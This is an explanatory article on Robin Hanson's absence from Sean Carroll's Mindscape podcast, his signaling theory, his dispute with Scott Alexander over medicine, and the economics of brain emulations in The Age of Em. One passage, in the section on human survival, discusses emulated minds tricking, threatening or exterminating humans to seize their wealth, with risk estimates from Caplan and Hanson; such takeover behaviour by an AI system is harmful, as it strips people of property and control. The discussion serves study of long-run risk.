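# Robin Hanson and Sean Carroll's Mindscape podcast: signaling, brain emulations and the far future

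## Has Robin Hanson been a guest on Mindscape?

Going by the episode titles, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has never been a guest on *Mindscape*, a weekly podcast of long interviews hosted by Sean Carroll, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University. Hanson's name is in none of the titles checked, which cover every episode from the launch in 2018 (episode 0) to the newest as of 30 November 2026 (episode 375), except episode 268, from about the beginning of March 2024. His views on hidden motives, brain emulations and the far future can be found in his books and papers, and in his interviews on many other programmes.

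### Who Hanson and Carroll are

Hanson is an associate professor. According to Closer To Truth's *Robin Hanson on the Age of AI and Large Language Models*, he is also a former research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied humanity's long-term prospects. He became known for three bodies of work that at first seem to have little in common.

Hanson's work on everyday life starts from signaling, which means spending money, time or effort to show others a quality they cannot see directly. He thinks signaling explains much of what happens in schools, hospitals and politics, and that people hide this from themselves as well as from others. He and the writer Kevin Simler make this case in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson forecasts an economy in which most workers are "ems", his word for whole brain emulations, which are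 particular people's brains scanned and run as software. In 2021 he and three co-authors published a model of alien civilizations that expand quickly across space, with estimates of how far away they are and when we might meet them.

Some economists will know Hanson first for his work on prediction markets, in which people bet on whether an event will happen and the price of the bet serves as a forecast. He helped design the Policy Analysis Market, a Pentagon-backed project that would have let traders bet on political events in the Middle East. The Pentagon dropped it in 2003 after an outcry over "terrorism futures". He has also proposed "futarchy", a form of government in which voters choose goals and the government uses betting markets to pick the policies most likely to reach them.

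According to Penguin Random House's *Sean Carroll*, Carroll is Homewood Professor of Natural Philosophy at Johns Hopkins and also holds a post at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. His books for general readers include *From Eternity to Here*, *The Big Picture* and *Something Deeply Hidden*, which defends the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. Hanson is known for other subjects but has also worked on many-worlds. His "mangled worlds" proposal is that large branches disrupt very small ones, and that this might explain why observers see the frequencies that quantum theory predicts.

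An economist who also writes about aliens would not be out of place on the show. In *About Mindscape*, Carroll sums up the format as "I talk to smart people about interesting ideas" and says the show's goal is to break down barriers between disciplines. His examples of topics include neuroscience, biology, games, religion and movies.

### The episode list

Carroll titles episodes with the guest's name followed by the subject, as in "Colin Camerer on the Neuroscience of Economic Thinking", and labels the ones he records alone "Solo". A list of titles is therefore good evidence of who has been on the programme.

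Most of the titles come from Carroll's website. His latest list ends with episode 375, with the sociologist Karen Lutfey Spencer on preparing for death, which he posted on 23 November 2026. Mindscape's podcast feed had nothing newer a week later. The titles for episodes 92 to 111 and 242 to 267 come from outside podcast directories. These seem reliable, since one directory overlaps with Carroll's list for episodes 80 to 91 and gives the same guests in the same order. The bonus episodes on these lists, such as one on the coronavirus in March 2020, do not feature Hanson either.

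Episode titles aren't enough to tell whether Carroll has ever talked about Hanson. Each month he records a three- or four-hour "Ask Me Anything" episode, or AMA, in which he answers questions from listeners who support the show. These have titles like "AMA | November 2026", so one could easily include a question about ems or the Great Filter (Hanson's name for whatever makes it rare for dead matter to give rise to a civilization that spreads across space), though an answer to a listener wouldn't count as an interview with Hanson. Carroll publishes the questions and a transcript with recent AMAs, so those can be searched.

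Hanson's absence doesn't mean much, because Carroll chooses guests informally and plenty of suitable people never come up. In Physics Today's *Cosmologist Sean Carroll on podcasting*, he recalls that he began with a long list off the top of his head, and that some guests are people he follows on Twitter or whose work he has read. Authors with a new book often volunteer, and he usually turns them down. He also doesn't avoid economists. Suresh Naidu, John Quiggin, Brad DeLong, Samuel Bowles and Alvin Roth have all been guests, and Camerer, who studies what happens in the brain when people make economic choices, appeared in November 2026.

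### Tyler Cowen and other near neighbours

The guest with the closest tie to Hanson is Tyler Cowen, a fellow economist at George Mason, who appeared on episode 19 in October 2018. Cowen had interviewed Hanson eight months earlier on his own podcast, *Conversations with Tyler*.

Cowen and Hanson are both concerned with the very long run. Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments*, which came out in the same month as the Mindscape episode, argues that societies should put great weight on sustained economic growth, because its benefits compound over generations and the welfare of people in the distant future matters nearly as much as our own. Hanson also thinks about growth over very long periods, but he puts more effort into predicting the future than into saying what we owe to it. Ems and expanding aliens are Hanson's subjects, and a listener is unlikely to get his arguments about them from his colleague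 Cowen.

Other Mindscape episodes cover subjects close to Hanson's, most often aliens. Mindscape's *Podcast Archives* list a January 2021 episode with the astronomer Avi Loeb on taking aliens seriously and a March 2022 episode with the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum on what they will be like. The astrophysicist Adam Frank took up the same question in December 2023, and in November 2025 the physicist Daniel Whiteson asked whether aliens would do physics as we do. On the human future, Carroll spoke to the astronomer Martin Rees in March 2020 about threats to humanity and what might come after it, and in August 2022 to William MacAskill, a philosopher who argues for giving much more weight to future generations.

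No episode title mentions brain emulation, but several episodes are relevant to it. On 24 August 2020, Carroll talked with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Oxford institute where Hanson was a research associate, about whether we live in a computer simulation. Hanson had published a paper in 2001 on how one ought to live if we do. The philosopher John Danaher had come on that May to talk about automation. Carroll (2020), in *Sean Carroll's Mindscape*, introduces him as a futurist who expects work to become optional and thinks this is a very good thing. In *The Age of Em*, by contrast, the ems work for a subsistence wage, which just covers the hardware and energy they run on. In April 2026, Bing Brunton discussed how the connectome, the wiring map of a nervous system, relates to the body it controls, which matters to anyone who hopes to run a scanned brain without its body.

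Carroll gives his own views in two episodes. In November 2023 he recorded a solo episode on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to the episode's notes, what these systems do is nothing like human thinking, and it is misleading to apply words like "intelligence" and "values" to them without care. In his holiday message a month later, he said that physics and cosmology would not allow immortality, even in principle.

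Mindscape has covered signaling less than the other two topics. In November 2023, the menswear writer Derek Guy discussed clothes, including how people use them to make a desired impression on others, which is close to Hanson's work. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook discussed a related subject, false beliefs, in October 2025. The usual explanation is that people reason their way to what they want to believe, but Pennycook thinks many false beliefs come from not bothering to think. Hanson, by contrast, treats motives as central.

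### Where to hear Hanson

The best place to begin on hidden motives is Cowen (2018), *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception*, because it has both video and a full transcript. Cowen recorded it on 6 February 2018 before an audience of economics graduate students at George Mason, and he opens with some of Hanson's best-known claims, including that politics is not about policy and medicine is not about health. A month later Robert Wiblin interviewed Hanson for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good. That long episode, *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018), applies the argument to medicine, charity, schooling and political opinion. Listeners who want to hear the ideas before they took their settled form in the book can go back to *EconTalk*, where Russ Roberts interviewed Hanson about health in May 2007 and about signaling in May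 2008.

Most of the interviews about ems date from 2016, when *The Age of Em* came out. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, released a podcast with Hanson on 13 June and a written Q&A the next day. The science journalist John Horgan published another written interview on *Scientific American*'s blog on 21 June. C-SPAN's Book TV filmed a talk by Hanson at a book festival at George Mason on 27 September and broadcast it on 30 October. Nikola Danaylov of the *Singularity Weblog* interviewed him in October 2016, after a two-part interview in February 2013.

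All of these predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to Hanson's views on today's AI. The 46-minute *Closer To Truth* interview is more useful for that. It comes from MindFest 2025, a two-day event on sentience and autonomy in AI, and covers artificial intelligence, whether AI could be conscious, prediction markets and astrobiology.

Hanson's fullest conversation about aliens is probably *Robin Hanson*, episode 292 of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, from June 2022. He explains how to work out where the aliens are from a few observations, including the current date in the history of the universe. He then sketches a timeline on which civilizations spread for a few billion years, meet, and stay in contact for around a hundred billion more. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's website has a transcript with links into the recording, which helps with an argument that depends on numbers. In March 2020,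 Hanson talked with Adam Ford, who runs the channel *Science, Technology & the Future*, about "burning the cosmic commons", Hanson's phrase for what may happen when colonists race one another across space and use up resources as they go.

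## Why does Hanson think people hide their motives?

Hanson thinks people hide their motives because the real ones often break social rules, and because people can't give away a selfish motive they are unaware of. He most wants to explain signaling. Economists already had a theory of signaling that involves no self-deception.

### Michael Spence's useless school

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can tell good workers from bad ones when every applicant claims to be good. Suppose there are two kinds of worker, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who can't tell them apart. The employer can see how long each applicant spent at school, though school teaches nothing useful. The burden of y years of schooling is y for the less productive workers but only y/2 for the more productive ones, perhaps because they find the exams easier.

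If employers pay 2 to anyone who has finished the course and 1 to everyone else, a less productive worker who enrolls nets 2 − y, which beats 1 only if y is less than 1. A more productive worker who enrolls nets 2 − y/2, which beats 1 as long as y is less than 2. So if y is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers enroll. For example, if y is 1.5, enrolling would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 instead of 1, while a more productive worker gets 1.25. Graduates are then worth more, as employers expected, so employers have no reason to change what they pay.

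This sorting can leave everyone worse off. If two thirds of workers are the more productive kind and there is no school, competing employers pay everyone the average, about 1.67. Once the school exists, the less productive get 1, and even the graduates keep less than 1.5 after the cost of the course. The more productive workers enroll anyway, because employers would assume they were worth only 1 if they didn't.

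Hanson thinks real schooling works largely like this, and takes much of his evidence from *The Case Against Education*, a book by his colleague Bryan Caplan. He told 80,000 Hours that the final years of high school and college each raise pay about three times as much as other years, though students learn no more in them. When he worked in Silicon Valley, he often sat in on Stanford classes without registering, and nobody minded, which is odd if students are paying for the classes. He accepts that schools also teach, look after children and help people meet future partners.

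The jump in pay at graduation is hard to explain if employers pay only for knowledge. But many students openly say they are there for the degree, so the jump isn't evidence of a hidden motive.

### From norms to self-deception

Hanson moved from physics and software into social science because large improvements seemed easy to find there, then noticed that almost nobody adopted them. *The Elephant in the Brain* grew partly out of this puzzle. He thinks this happens because reformers offer people better ways to get what they say they want, such as learning or health, when people mostly want something else.

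Simler and Hanson's explanation begins with norms. Other animals have habits, but humans have rules about how to behave and are supposed to act when they see someone break one. Many of these rules concern motives. If I hit you by accident, you may forgive me, but if I hit you on purpose, you and your friends may punish me. People therefore watch one another for bad motives and keep a respectable account of their own ready in case anyone asks.

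A deliberate lie is risky under that kind of scrutiny, because the liar knows the truth and may let it slip. Someone who sincerely believes the flattering story avoids that risk. Hanson compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who has to explain decisions that someone else made.

The best-known evidence for the press secretary idea comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In one experiment, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues showed a snow scene to the half that doesn't speak and a chicken's foot to the half that does. The patient's left hand picked a picture of a shovel, which matched the snow. When asked why, the patient said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. People can evidently invent a reason and believe it. But the patient had nothing to be ashamed of, so the experiment is weak evidence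 that healthy people do this to conceal selfishness.

Hanson thinks some people are more deceived than others. He told 80,000 Hours that people are franker in a bar than in a school application letter, and that they most resist the idea of hidden motives when it concerns something they hold sacred. An atheist will readily believe that churchgoers have hidden motives, but a teacher may have more trouble believing it of students.

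### Signaling without self-deception

Hanson often hears that people who seem to be signaling are just following their authentic feelings. Econlib (2017) quotes his reply that people eat because they are hungry, yet nobody objects when a biologist explains eating by the need for nutrition. Hunger is the immediate cause of eating, and the need for nutrition is the reason hunger exists. A love of art could likewise be sincere and still exist because it impresses people.

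This answers the objection well, but it doesn't show that people hide their motives. Nobody would say that a thirsty person has a secret motive of avoiding dehydration. To show that a motive is hidden, Hanson needs evidence that people would be embarrassed by it or deny it, which is why norms matter so much to his argument.

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University and the guest on Mindscape episode 337, studies signals without considering self-knowledge. His models have a sender, a receiver and a payoff for each, and they apply to animals as well as people. In a 2013 paper, he, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger showed that signals can stay partly honest even when sending them takes too few resources to deter every liar. That helps Hanson's argument, since much of what he calls showing off takes fairly few resources. But when sender and receiver want the same thing, the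 sender has no reason to lie, so a signal can be reliable even if sending it takes no resources. Some conversation must be like that, so communication alone isn't evidence of showing off.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, the guest on episode 329, comes closer to Hanson's subject. He works on common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows that everyone else knows. With Martin Nowak and James Lee, he argued in 2008 that people hint at bribes and sexual advances because a hint lets both sides pretend that nothing happened. Cowen asked Hanson why anyone would fall for one such hint, an invitation to come up and see some etchings. Hanson said it gives the guest an excuse, and compared it to drinking in the street from a bottle in a paper bag. The police know what is in the bag, but they can claim they didn't, so they needn't make an arrest.

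Pinker's account supports Hanson's view of how people get around norms. A thin pretext is often enough, because enforcing a rule is a nuisance most people would rather avoid. But neither the drinker nor the officer is fooled, even about their own motives. Self-deception helps only when someone is really trying to catch the lie. Pinker made much the same point in a 2011 commentary, where he called self-deception a powerful theory that people apply too widely.

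### How much does signaling explain?

When Cowen asked for a blunt estimate, Hanson said that signaling accounts for "well over 90 percent" of human behavior in a rich society. Pressed for exceptions, he gave the example of scratching yourself.

Cowen's best objection was that nobody evolved to visit the Minneapolis Institute of Art at 74, so old people may go because of an accidental mixture of very general human traits, and signaling may have little to do with it. Hanson answered that evolution gave us responses to cues, such as whether something is expensive or hard to do, and that art triggers those responses. This may well explain why people find art impressive, but it doesn't show that a retired visitor gains any allies by going. If such visitors gain none, Cowen's word "accidental" seems about right.

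Cowen also asked about introverts, who seem to do the opposite of signaling. Hanson suggested that they are like eggs, with one shell and nothing more hidden beneath it, and that this shows others they can be trusted. If staying at home can also be a signal, it is hard to think of evidence that would count against the 90 percent figure.

Cowen also suggested that people enjoy signaling, in which case there may be nothing to fix. Hanson largely agreed as far as individuals go, but he objects to the harm signalers do to one another, as Spence's graduates do. He said that young men might love proving their strength in battle every day until they die at 25, but society would still lose a great deal. He would like audiences to be better informed, so that people have to do something useful to impress them.

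Julia Galef had interviewed Hanson about the same theory in Rationally Speaking's *Most human behavior is signaling* (2015). They discussed why simplicity is a virtue in a theory and how to decide what to expect before looking at the evidence. Simplicity is the main attraction of Hanson's view, since one motive replaces a different explanation for each of a dozen institutions. But the expectations have to come first, and each of the book's ten case studies starts with the usual story about an area of life, collects facts that don't fit it, and then proposes another motive that fits them better. An author who works in that order can nearly always find a motive that fits.

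Hanson is more careful when he isn't giving a blunt estimate. He told 80,000 Hours that the usual motives are real but smaller than we like to admit. The excuse that the dog ate your homework works only because dogs sometimes do eat homework. Judging which motive is bigger takes data, and Hanson has the most data on medicine.

### Medicine as a test

When Charles II of England fell ill in 1685, his doctors blistered his skin, prodded him with a red-hot poker and gave him drops made from a human skull. Hanson suspects that, whatever the doctors believed about these remedies, they also needed everyone to see that they had done all they could. He thinks families today push medicine on one another for a similar reason, to show that they care. Daniel and Mitch Belkin, who interviewed him about health care, call this the "conspicuous caring" hypothesis. If it is right, people should buy medicine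 beyond the point where it improves their health and take little interest in which treatments work.

Hanson's favorite evidence about the amount of medicine people get is an experiment that RAND, an American research institute, ran between 1971 and 1982. As Brook, Keeler and colleagues describe in *The Health Insurance Experiment* (2006), RAND recruited 2,750 families, with more than 7,700 members under 65, and insured them for three to five years. It randomly assigned families either to free care or to plans under which they paid 25, 50 or 95 percent of their bills, up to a yearly cap of $1,000 or less. Compared with people who got free care, those who paid a share made one or two fewer visits to the doctor each year and had 20 percent fewer hospital stays, and those on the 95 percent plan spent about 30 percent less.

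On average, the people who used less care were no less healthy. But the poorest and sickest 6 percent did better with free care on 4 of the 30 conditions that RAND measured. The most important was high blood pressure. Brook and colleagues projected that free care would cut deaths among people with the condition by about 10 percent.

Participation in the experiment was uneven across the plans, which weakens all these comparisons. In *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later* (2012), Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein report that 88 percent of the people offered free care completed the experiment, against 63 percent of those offered the 95 percent plan. The people left in each group at the end differed in how often they had seen a doctor before the experiment began. After correcting for this as best they could, Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein still found that people use less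 care when they have to pay, though they could no longer be sure of that for hospital care. They didn't re-examine the health results.

Oregon provided a second experiment in 2008, when it had room for only some of the people who wanted Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The state held a lottery, drawing about 30,000 names from a waiting list of almost 90,000. Two years later, Baicker, Taubman and colleagues (*The Oregon Experiment*, 2013) compared 6,387 winners with 5,842 people who had not won. Many winners never enrolled, so winning raised the chance of having Medicaid by only 24 percentage points. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference between the groups by about four to estimate the effect of the insurance itself.

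On that estimate, Medicaid raised spending on care by $1,172 a year, or about 35 percent. It nearly eliminated ruinous medical bills and cut the share of people who screened positive for depression by 9 percentage points, from 30 percent. Blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar did not change significantly.

Hanson reads both experiments as evidence that extra medicine does little for health. In *RAND Health Insurance Experiment*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he sets aside two of RAND's positive results. Free care improved eyesight, but he counts glasses as physics rather than medicine. It also lowered blood pressure, but a difference that large had a 3 percent probability of arising by chance, and about one such result would be expected among thirty measures. In *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, he noted that more than two thirds of the first-year gain in how healthy people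 said they felt had appeared before the lottery winners got any extra treatment. He attributes that part to the comfort of being insured.

Even if Hanson is right about all of this, it doesn't follow that people buy the extra medicine to show that they care. Brook and colleagues found that patients who had to pay cut back on effective and ineffective care about equally, which suggests that they couldn't tell one from the other. Hanson would say they never learned the difference because nobody they wanted to impress knew it either. But frightened people who trust their doctors would behave the same way, especially when an insurer is paying. Hanson told Cowen that people will choose treatments more carefully when those around them know which ones work. That prediction could separate the two explanations, but neither experiment varied what patients' families and friends knew.

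### Scott Alexander's criticism

Health economists had already objected in 2007, when Hanson proposed that America cut its medical spending in half. According to Cato Unbound's *Half Right* (2007), David Cutler called the argument "too simplistic" because new treatments are expensive but worth the money, and Dana Goldman thought Hanson was half right. In April 2024 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that medicine does work, which he took Hanson to deny.

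Alexander began with how people fare once they are ill, since better food and sanitation can't explain much of that. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell from 20 percent in 1995 to 12.4 percent in 2015, although the 2015 patients were on average 2.7 years older.

He then argued that the insurance experiments were too weak to test whether medicine works. Insurance has to get people to a doctor, the doctor has to make a diagnosis and prescribe something, and the treatment has to work. The measurable effect shrinks at each step. In Oregon, Medicaid raised the share of people on diabetes drugs by about 5 percentage points, from 6.4 percent. Those drugs lower a standard measure of blood sugar by about 1 point, so the average for the whole group should have fallen by about 0.05. The study couldn't have detected a change that small, because its margin of error ran from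 a fall of 0.09 to a rise of 0.11.

Alexander later compared the method to giving people vouchers for guns and counting murders. If the vouchers led to only three more murders, which could be chance, nobody would conclude that bullets are harmless.

This is a strong objection to using the experiments as evidence about particular drugs, but a weaker one to using them as evidence against the claim that large amounts of extra care bring large gains in health. Baicker and colleagues admit that their study could have missed worthwhile effects on individual measures, but they could rule out a fall of more than 20 percent in the predicted ten-year risk of heart disease.

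Hanson first replied that he doesn't hold the view Alexander criticized. In *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*, he quotes *The Elephant in the Brain* as saying that modern medicine is "often very effective", and that the question is whether spending $7,000 a year on it is better for us than spending $5,000. He adds that if he thought all medicine was useless, he would have proposed cutting all of it.

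They also disagreed about a much larger experiment. In 2017 the American tax authority fined 4.5 million people for lacking health insurance, and sent 3.9 million of them, chosen at random, a letter urging them to buy some. Jacob Goldin, Ithai Lurie and Janet McCubbin found one fewer death for every 1,648 letters among 45- to 64-year-olds who had been uninsured. Hanson objected that the result was much weaker for most of the other age ranges the researchers had tried. Goldin replied that the choice was principled, since younger people rarely die and fewer of them bought insurance because of the letter, so including them was bound to blur the result.

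Alexander still couldn't see how Hanson's position was consistent. He argued that if we can't tell good treatments from bad ones, cutting medicine in half would mean cutting blindly, and if we can, we should just drop the bad ones, as most doctors would agree. In *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine*, Hanson said that we can tell, at least roughly. Patients can ask how strongly their doctor recommends a treatment, whether small hospitals and low-spending regions use it, and whether they would pay for it themselves. This advice is sensible, but it is somewhat at odds with an older passage Alexander had quoted, where Hanson says that doctors don't seem to see any difference between the care everyone gets and the extra care only some people get.

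Alexander accepted the clarification, apologized for his suspicion and called the position "pretty reasonable", though he still disagreed about the insurance studies. His last post on the dispute, *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*, includes a study that casts doubt on one of Hanson's tests, which is to ask whether you would pay for a treatment yourself. Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, gave some 65-year-olds a smaller drug budget than others because of their birth month. For every $100 a month less in the budget, deaths rose by about 14 percent. The patients at highest risk cut back the most on the drugs that would have helped them most, such as statins. In a survey, only a third of 65-year-olds thought stopping their drugs for up to a month could do serious harm.

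## What would an economy of brain emulations be like, and how does Hanson see AI?

Hanson expects an economy of brain emulations ("ems") to be crowded and fast-growing, with low wages and with ordinary humans living off their investments on its margins. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) reaches this conclusion by assuming that ems become cheap and then applying standard economics and other social science. He also assumed that ems would arrive before any other AI able to replace human workers, which now looks unlikely.

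In his jacket blurb for *The Age of Em*, Carroll credits Hanson with "intelligence, imagination, and courage" and recommends the book to anyone who wants to look a hundred or a thousand years ahead, but he doesn't say whether he expects ems to exist.

### From a scanned brain to a $2 wage

In a talk on emulation, Hanson says ems need three technologies. The first two are plenty of fast, parallel computing and a way to scan a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail. The third is a good model of each type of brain cell, showing how it turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and how its own state changes. With all three, engineers could build a working copy of someone's brain without understanding how the brain thinks.

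A cell contains far more chemistry than anyone could simulate, so the plan works only if most of it can be left out. Hanson argued on The Jim Rutt Show that it can, because signal-processing systems usually keep the parts that carry the signal fairly separate from the rest, as insulation separates a wire from its surroundings. Rutt replied that evolved systems, unlike engineered ones, have their parts tangled together.

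Once one em exists, a second costs only the hardware to run it, and it starts with all the skills and memories of the first. Suppose, for illustration, that an em's hardware and energy cost $2 an hour and its work earns $50. Whoever pays for another copy clears $48 an hour, so people keep adding copies. The new copies take on less and less valuable work and underbid the old ones, until another copy is no longer worth making. By then the wage is close to $2 an hour, which few humans could live on.

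Hanson gave Gizmodo a fuller formula, in which the wage falls to the hardware cost, plus the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two good ems to compete for the same kind of job. If training costs $100,000 and an em then works 2,000 hours, training adds $50 an hour for a single em but only 5 cents if a thousand copies share it. Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 people have been scanned, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the hardware cost, which is at most $8 in this example.

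Copying the best lawyer costs no more than copying an average one, so employers would want the best. Hanson therefore expects most ems to be copies of about a thousand people, with all the copies of one person forming a "clan". Talent would no longer earn much extra, because the most talented ems would be as plentiful as any others. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson says the em economy would have more lawyers and fewer janitors than ours, since lawyers would no longer be more expensive.

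Ems are poor and work for half or more of their waking hours, but mostly in comfortable virtual offices, without hunger or illness. Many are "spurs", copies that an em makes for a task of a few hours. After the task, a spur ends or retires to a much slower speed. Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur as a decision about what to remember rather than as death.

The low wage assumes that enough ems are willing to be copied and that they don't organize to avoid competing. The first assumption is easy to accept, since a few willing people can be copied into any number of workers. The second is more doubtful. If a clan of accountants limited its numbers and held its wage at $20 an hour, each member would keep $18 after costs. But a rival clan that was nearly as good could offer to work for $10, so the limit would work only if every clan that could do the job joined it.

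Governments could impose such a limit, and Hanson accepts that strong global coordination would keep wages up. But he thinks it would require a level of surveillance that is hard to manage, presumably because anyone with spare computers could run extra workers in secret. Clans might instead try to set the limit by contract, but a reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that an em that would otherwise not exist has little reason to honor a contract against working for low wages.

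Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan asks why employers who can choose a thousand people to copy out of billions wouldn't pick the most docile and robot-like. If they did, most of the book's details would be wrong, because they come from analogy with ordinary people. Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. This shows that people can work very hard and stay recognizable, but not how far selection would go, since nineteenth-century employers couldn't staff a factory with copies of one obedient man.

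Caplan also asks why the owners of ems wouldn't torture them to make them work. Hanson doesn't rule out slavery, but says threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical labor. He says the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and nobody gets good work out of them by hurting them.

### Fast minds and monthly doublings

An em with more processors can think faster, at a cost roughly in proportion to its speed. Hanson expects ems to run at anywhere from a millionth to a million times human speed, with a typical em at about 1,000 times. A robot body that felt natural at that typical speed would be two millimeters tall.

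This is also why he puts ems in a few dense cities. A signal traveling at the speed of light takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to go 15 kilometers and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to a typical em. Beyond that distance, conversation starts to lag.

Hanson expects the em economy to double about every month. Today we can build machines quickly, but each new worker takes about twenty years. If factories can make workers too, the economy can grow as fast as factories can reproduce themselves. Hanson's example is a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks.

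His other argument comes from history. By his figures, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. It doubled seven to ten times in each of these periods, which he calls growth modes, and foraging and farming both gave way to a much faster mode. If that happens again, the economy should double every few weeks or months in the next mode, which could begin within about a century.

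Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, worked this out from 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. In his 2000 revision, he fitted two models. One adds several steadily growing economies together. The other, which he preferred, lets each transition be sudden or gradual. Both have the same number of adjustable parameters and fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, but they give different forecasts.

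| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, Hanson's preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed mode from 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

Hanson gets the last row by assuming that the next speed-up will be as large as one of the earlier ones. He preferred the second model because he couldn't say what the 58-year mode was. But the other model could give a doubling time of four years instead of about two weeks, which would still be extraordinary but would give people much more time to react. In the preferred model, industry is also heading toward a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of about 12 percent a year, whereas the world economy has lately grown at about 3 percent.

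The early data are also poor, because figures for ancient output come from estimates of ancient population. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who has modeled the same history says the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may give no more insight than a verbal debate. Hanson calls his estimates "fantastic predictions" drawn from a few data points, and says they only give an idea of how big a change to watch for.

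Caplan calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning to natural resources, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the current growth rate. Hanson replies that someone could have raised the same objection before farming or industry, and that a city or nation that removed these obstacles might quickly dominate the world. His reply is a good answer to the claim that such growth is impossible, but it doesn't make a doubling time of one month a better estimate than five years.

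### Would humans survive it?

In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Seth Baum (2017) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute praises the book as by far the most detailed description of an em world, but thinks it is too hopeful about humans. Hanson says that people who own part of the em economy could stay rich, while everyone else would be "likely to starve". Baum doubts that even the owners would be safe, because ems so much more capable than humans could trick or threaten them out of their wealth.

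In *Baum on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that clever people have never taken everything from everyone else. Retirees, for example, keep great wealth although they are weaker than the young. He concedes in the book that retirees are protected partly by younger people who expect to retire themselves, whereas no em expects to become human. He still hopes ems will leave human property alone, because their own savings depend on the same courts and banks.

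That protection would have to last a long time by em standards. Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property and, assuming about a hundred generations a year, gets a risk of about 40 percent per calendar year. If a generation is 25 years and ems run at 1,000 times human speed, there would be about forty generations a year, and the risk would be about 18 percent. Hanson replies that "a reasonable hope" doesn't mean "don't worry". After the two men debated robots in October 2016, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson saw a 30 percent chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson wrote underneath that he had meant at most 30 percent.

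Baum also calls the book's support for ems "quite possibly dangerous". Hanson says he tried not to take much of a position, and in Klein (2016), *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, he says he isn't advocating for a world of ems. Baum's view is more convincing, since the book proposes subsidies to make the em era come sooner.

### How far emulation has come

Brain mapping is going well, but only for small brains. In 2024 researchers published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. In 2025 another team published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse brain with about half a billion connections.

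Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard neuroscientist and the guest on *Mindscape* episode 298, worked with colleagues at Google to map a cubic millimeter of human cortex in 2024. The images took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes, and a whole brain is more than a million times larger than that sample.

Hanson's plan also requires more than a map. Scientists have had the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, but they still can't reproduce everything the worm does, largely because the diagram doesn't show how each cell responds to its signals. An emulated brain would also need a body, or a good imitation of one, to send it the signals it expects. Bing Brunton discusses the link between brain and body on episode 352.

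These problems leave emulation well behind other AI. PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds* summarizes an analysis of a 2025 report on the field. The analysis puts emulation decades away and considers it unlikely to matter much to the arrival of advanced AI, because scanning is slow and costly and emulations would need far more expensive computing than systems designed as AI from the start.

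### The wrong order?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected other AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. Explaining why to Rutt in 2019, he said he had asked AI researchers what share of the distance to human level their own subfields had covered in the past 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

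Rutt thought software would succeed before ems did, because it can earn money at every stage of development, whereas a half-finished em is worth little. Software also needn't copy human weaknesses such as a short working memory. Hanson agreed that ems are closer to all or nothing, but thought that people who hoped to live forever might pay for them. He added that if ems were better than software at a substantial share of jobs, his scenario would still describe those jobs.

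Language models have made Rutt's guess look much better than Hanson's. Zvi's 2026 newsletter *AI #170* mentions a lawyer who found earlier models unusable because they made things up but now relies on a newer one. It also quotes Hanson describing language models as something that sits next to him all the time and does what he tells it.

Hanson still defends the em scenario. In the book, he gave at least a 5 percent chance that his analysis would be a useful guide to the future. In a later post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he raised this to 80 percent because he thought the scenario would still be relevant if working ems earned only 10 percent of world income. The bet he offers starts when ems are as cheap as the median human worker, so it wouldn't be settled if other AI arrived first. In 2026 he gave a talk, also titled *The Age of EM*, for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes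 new technologies.

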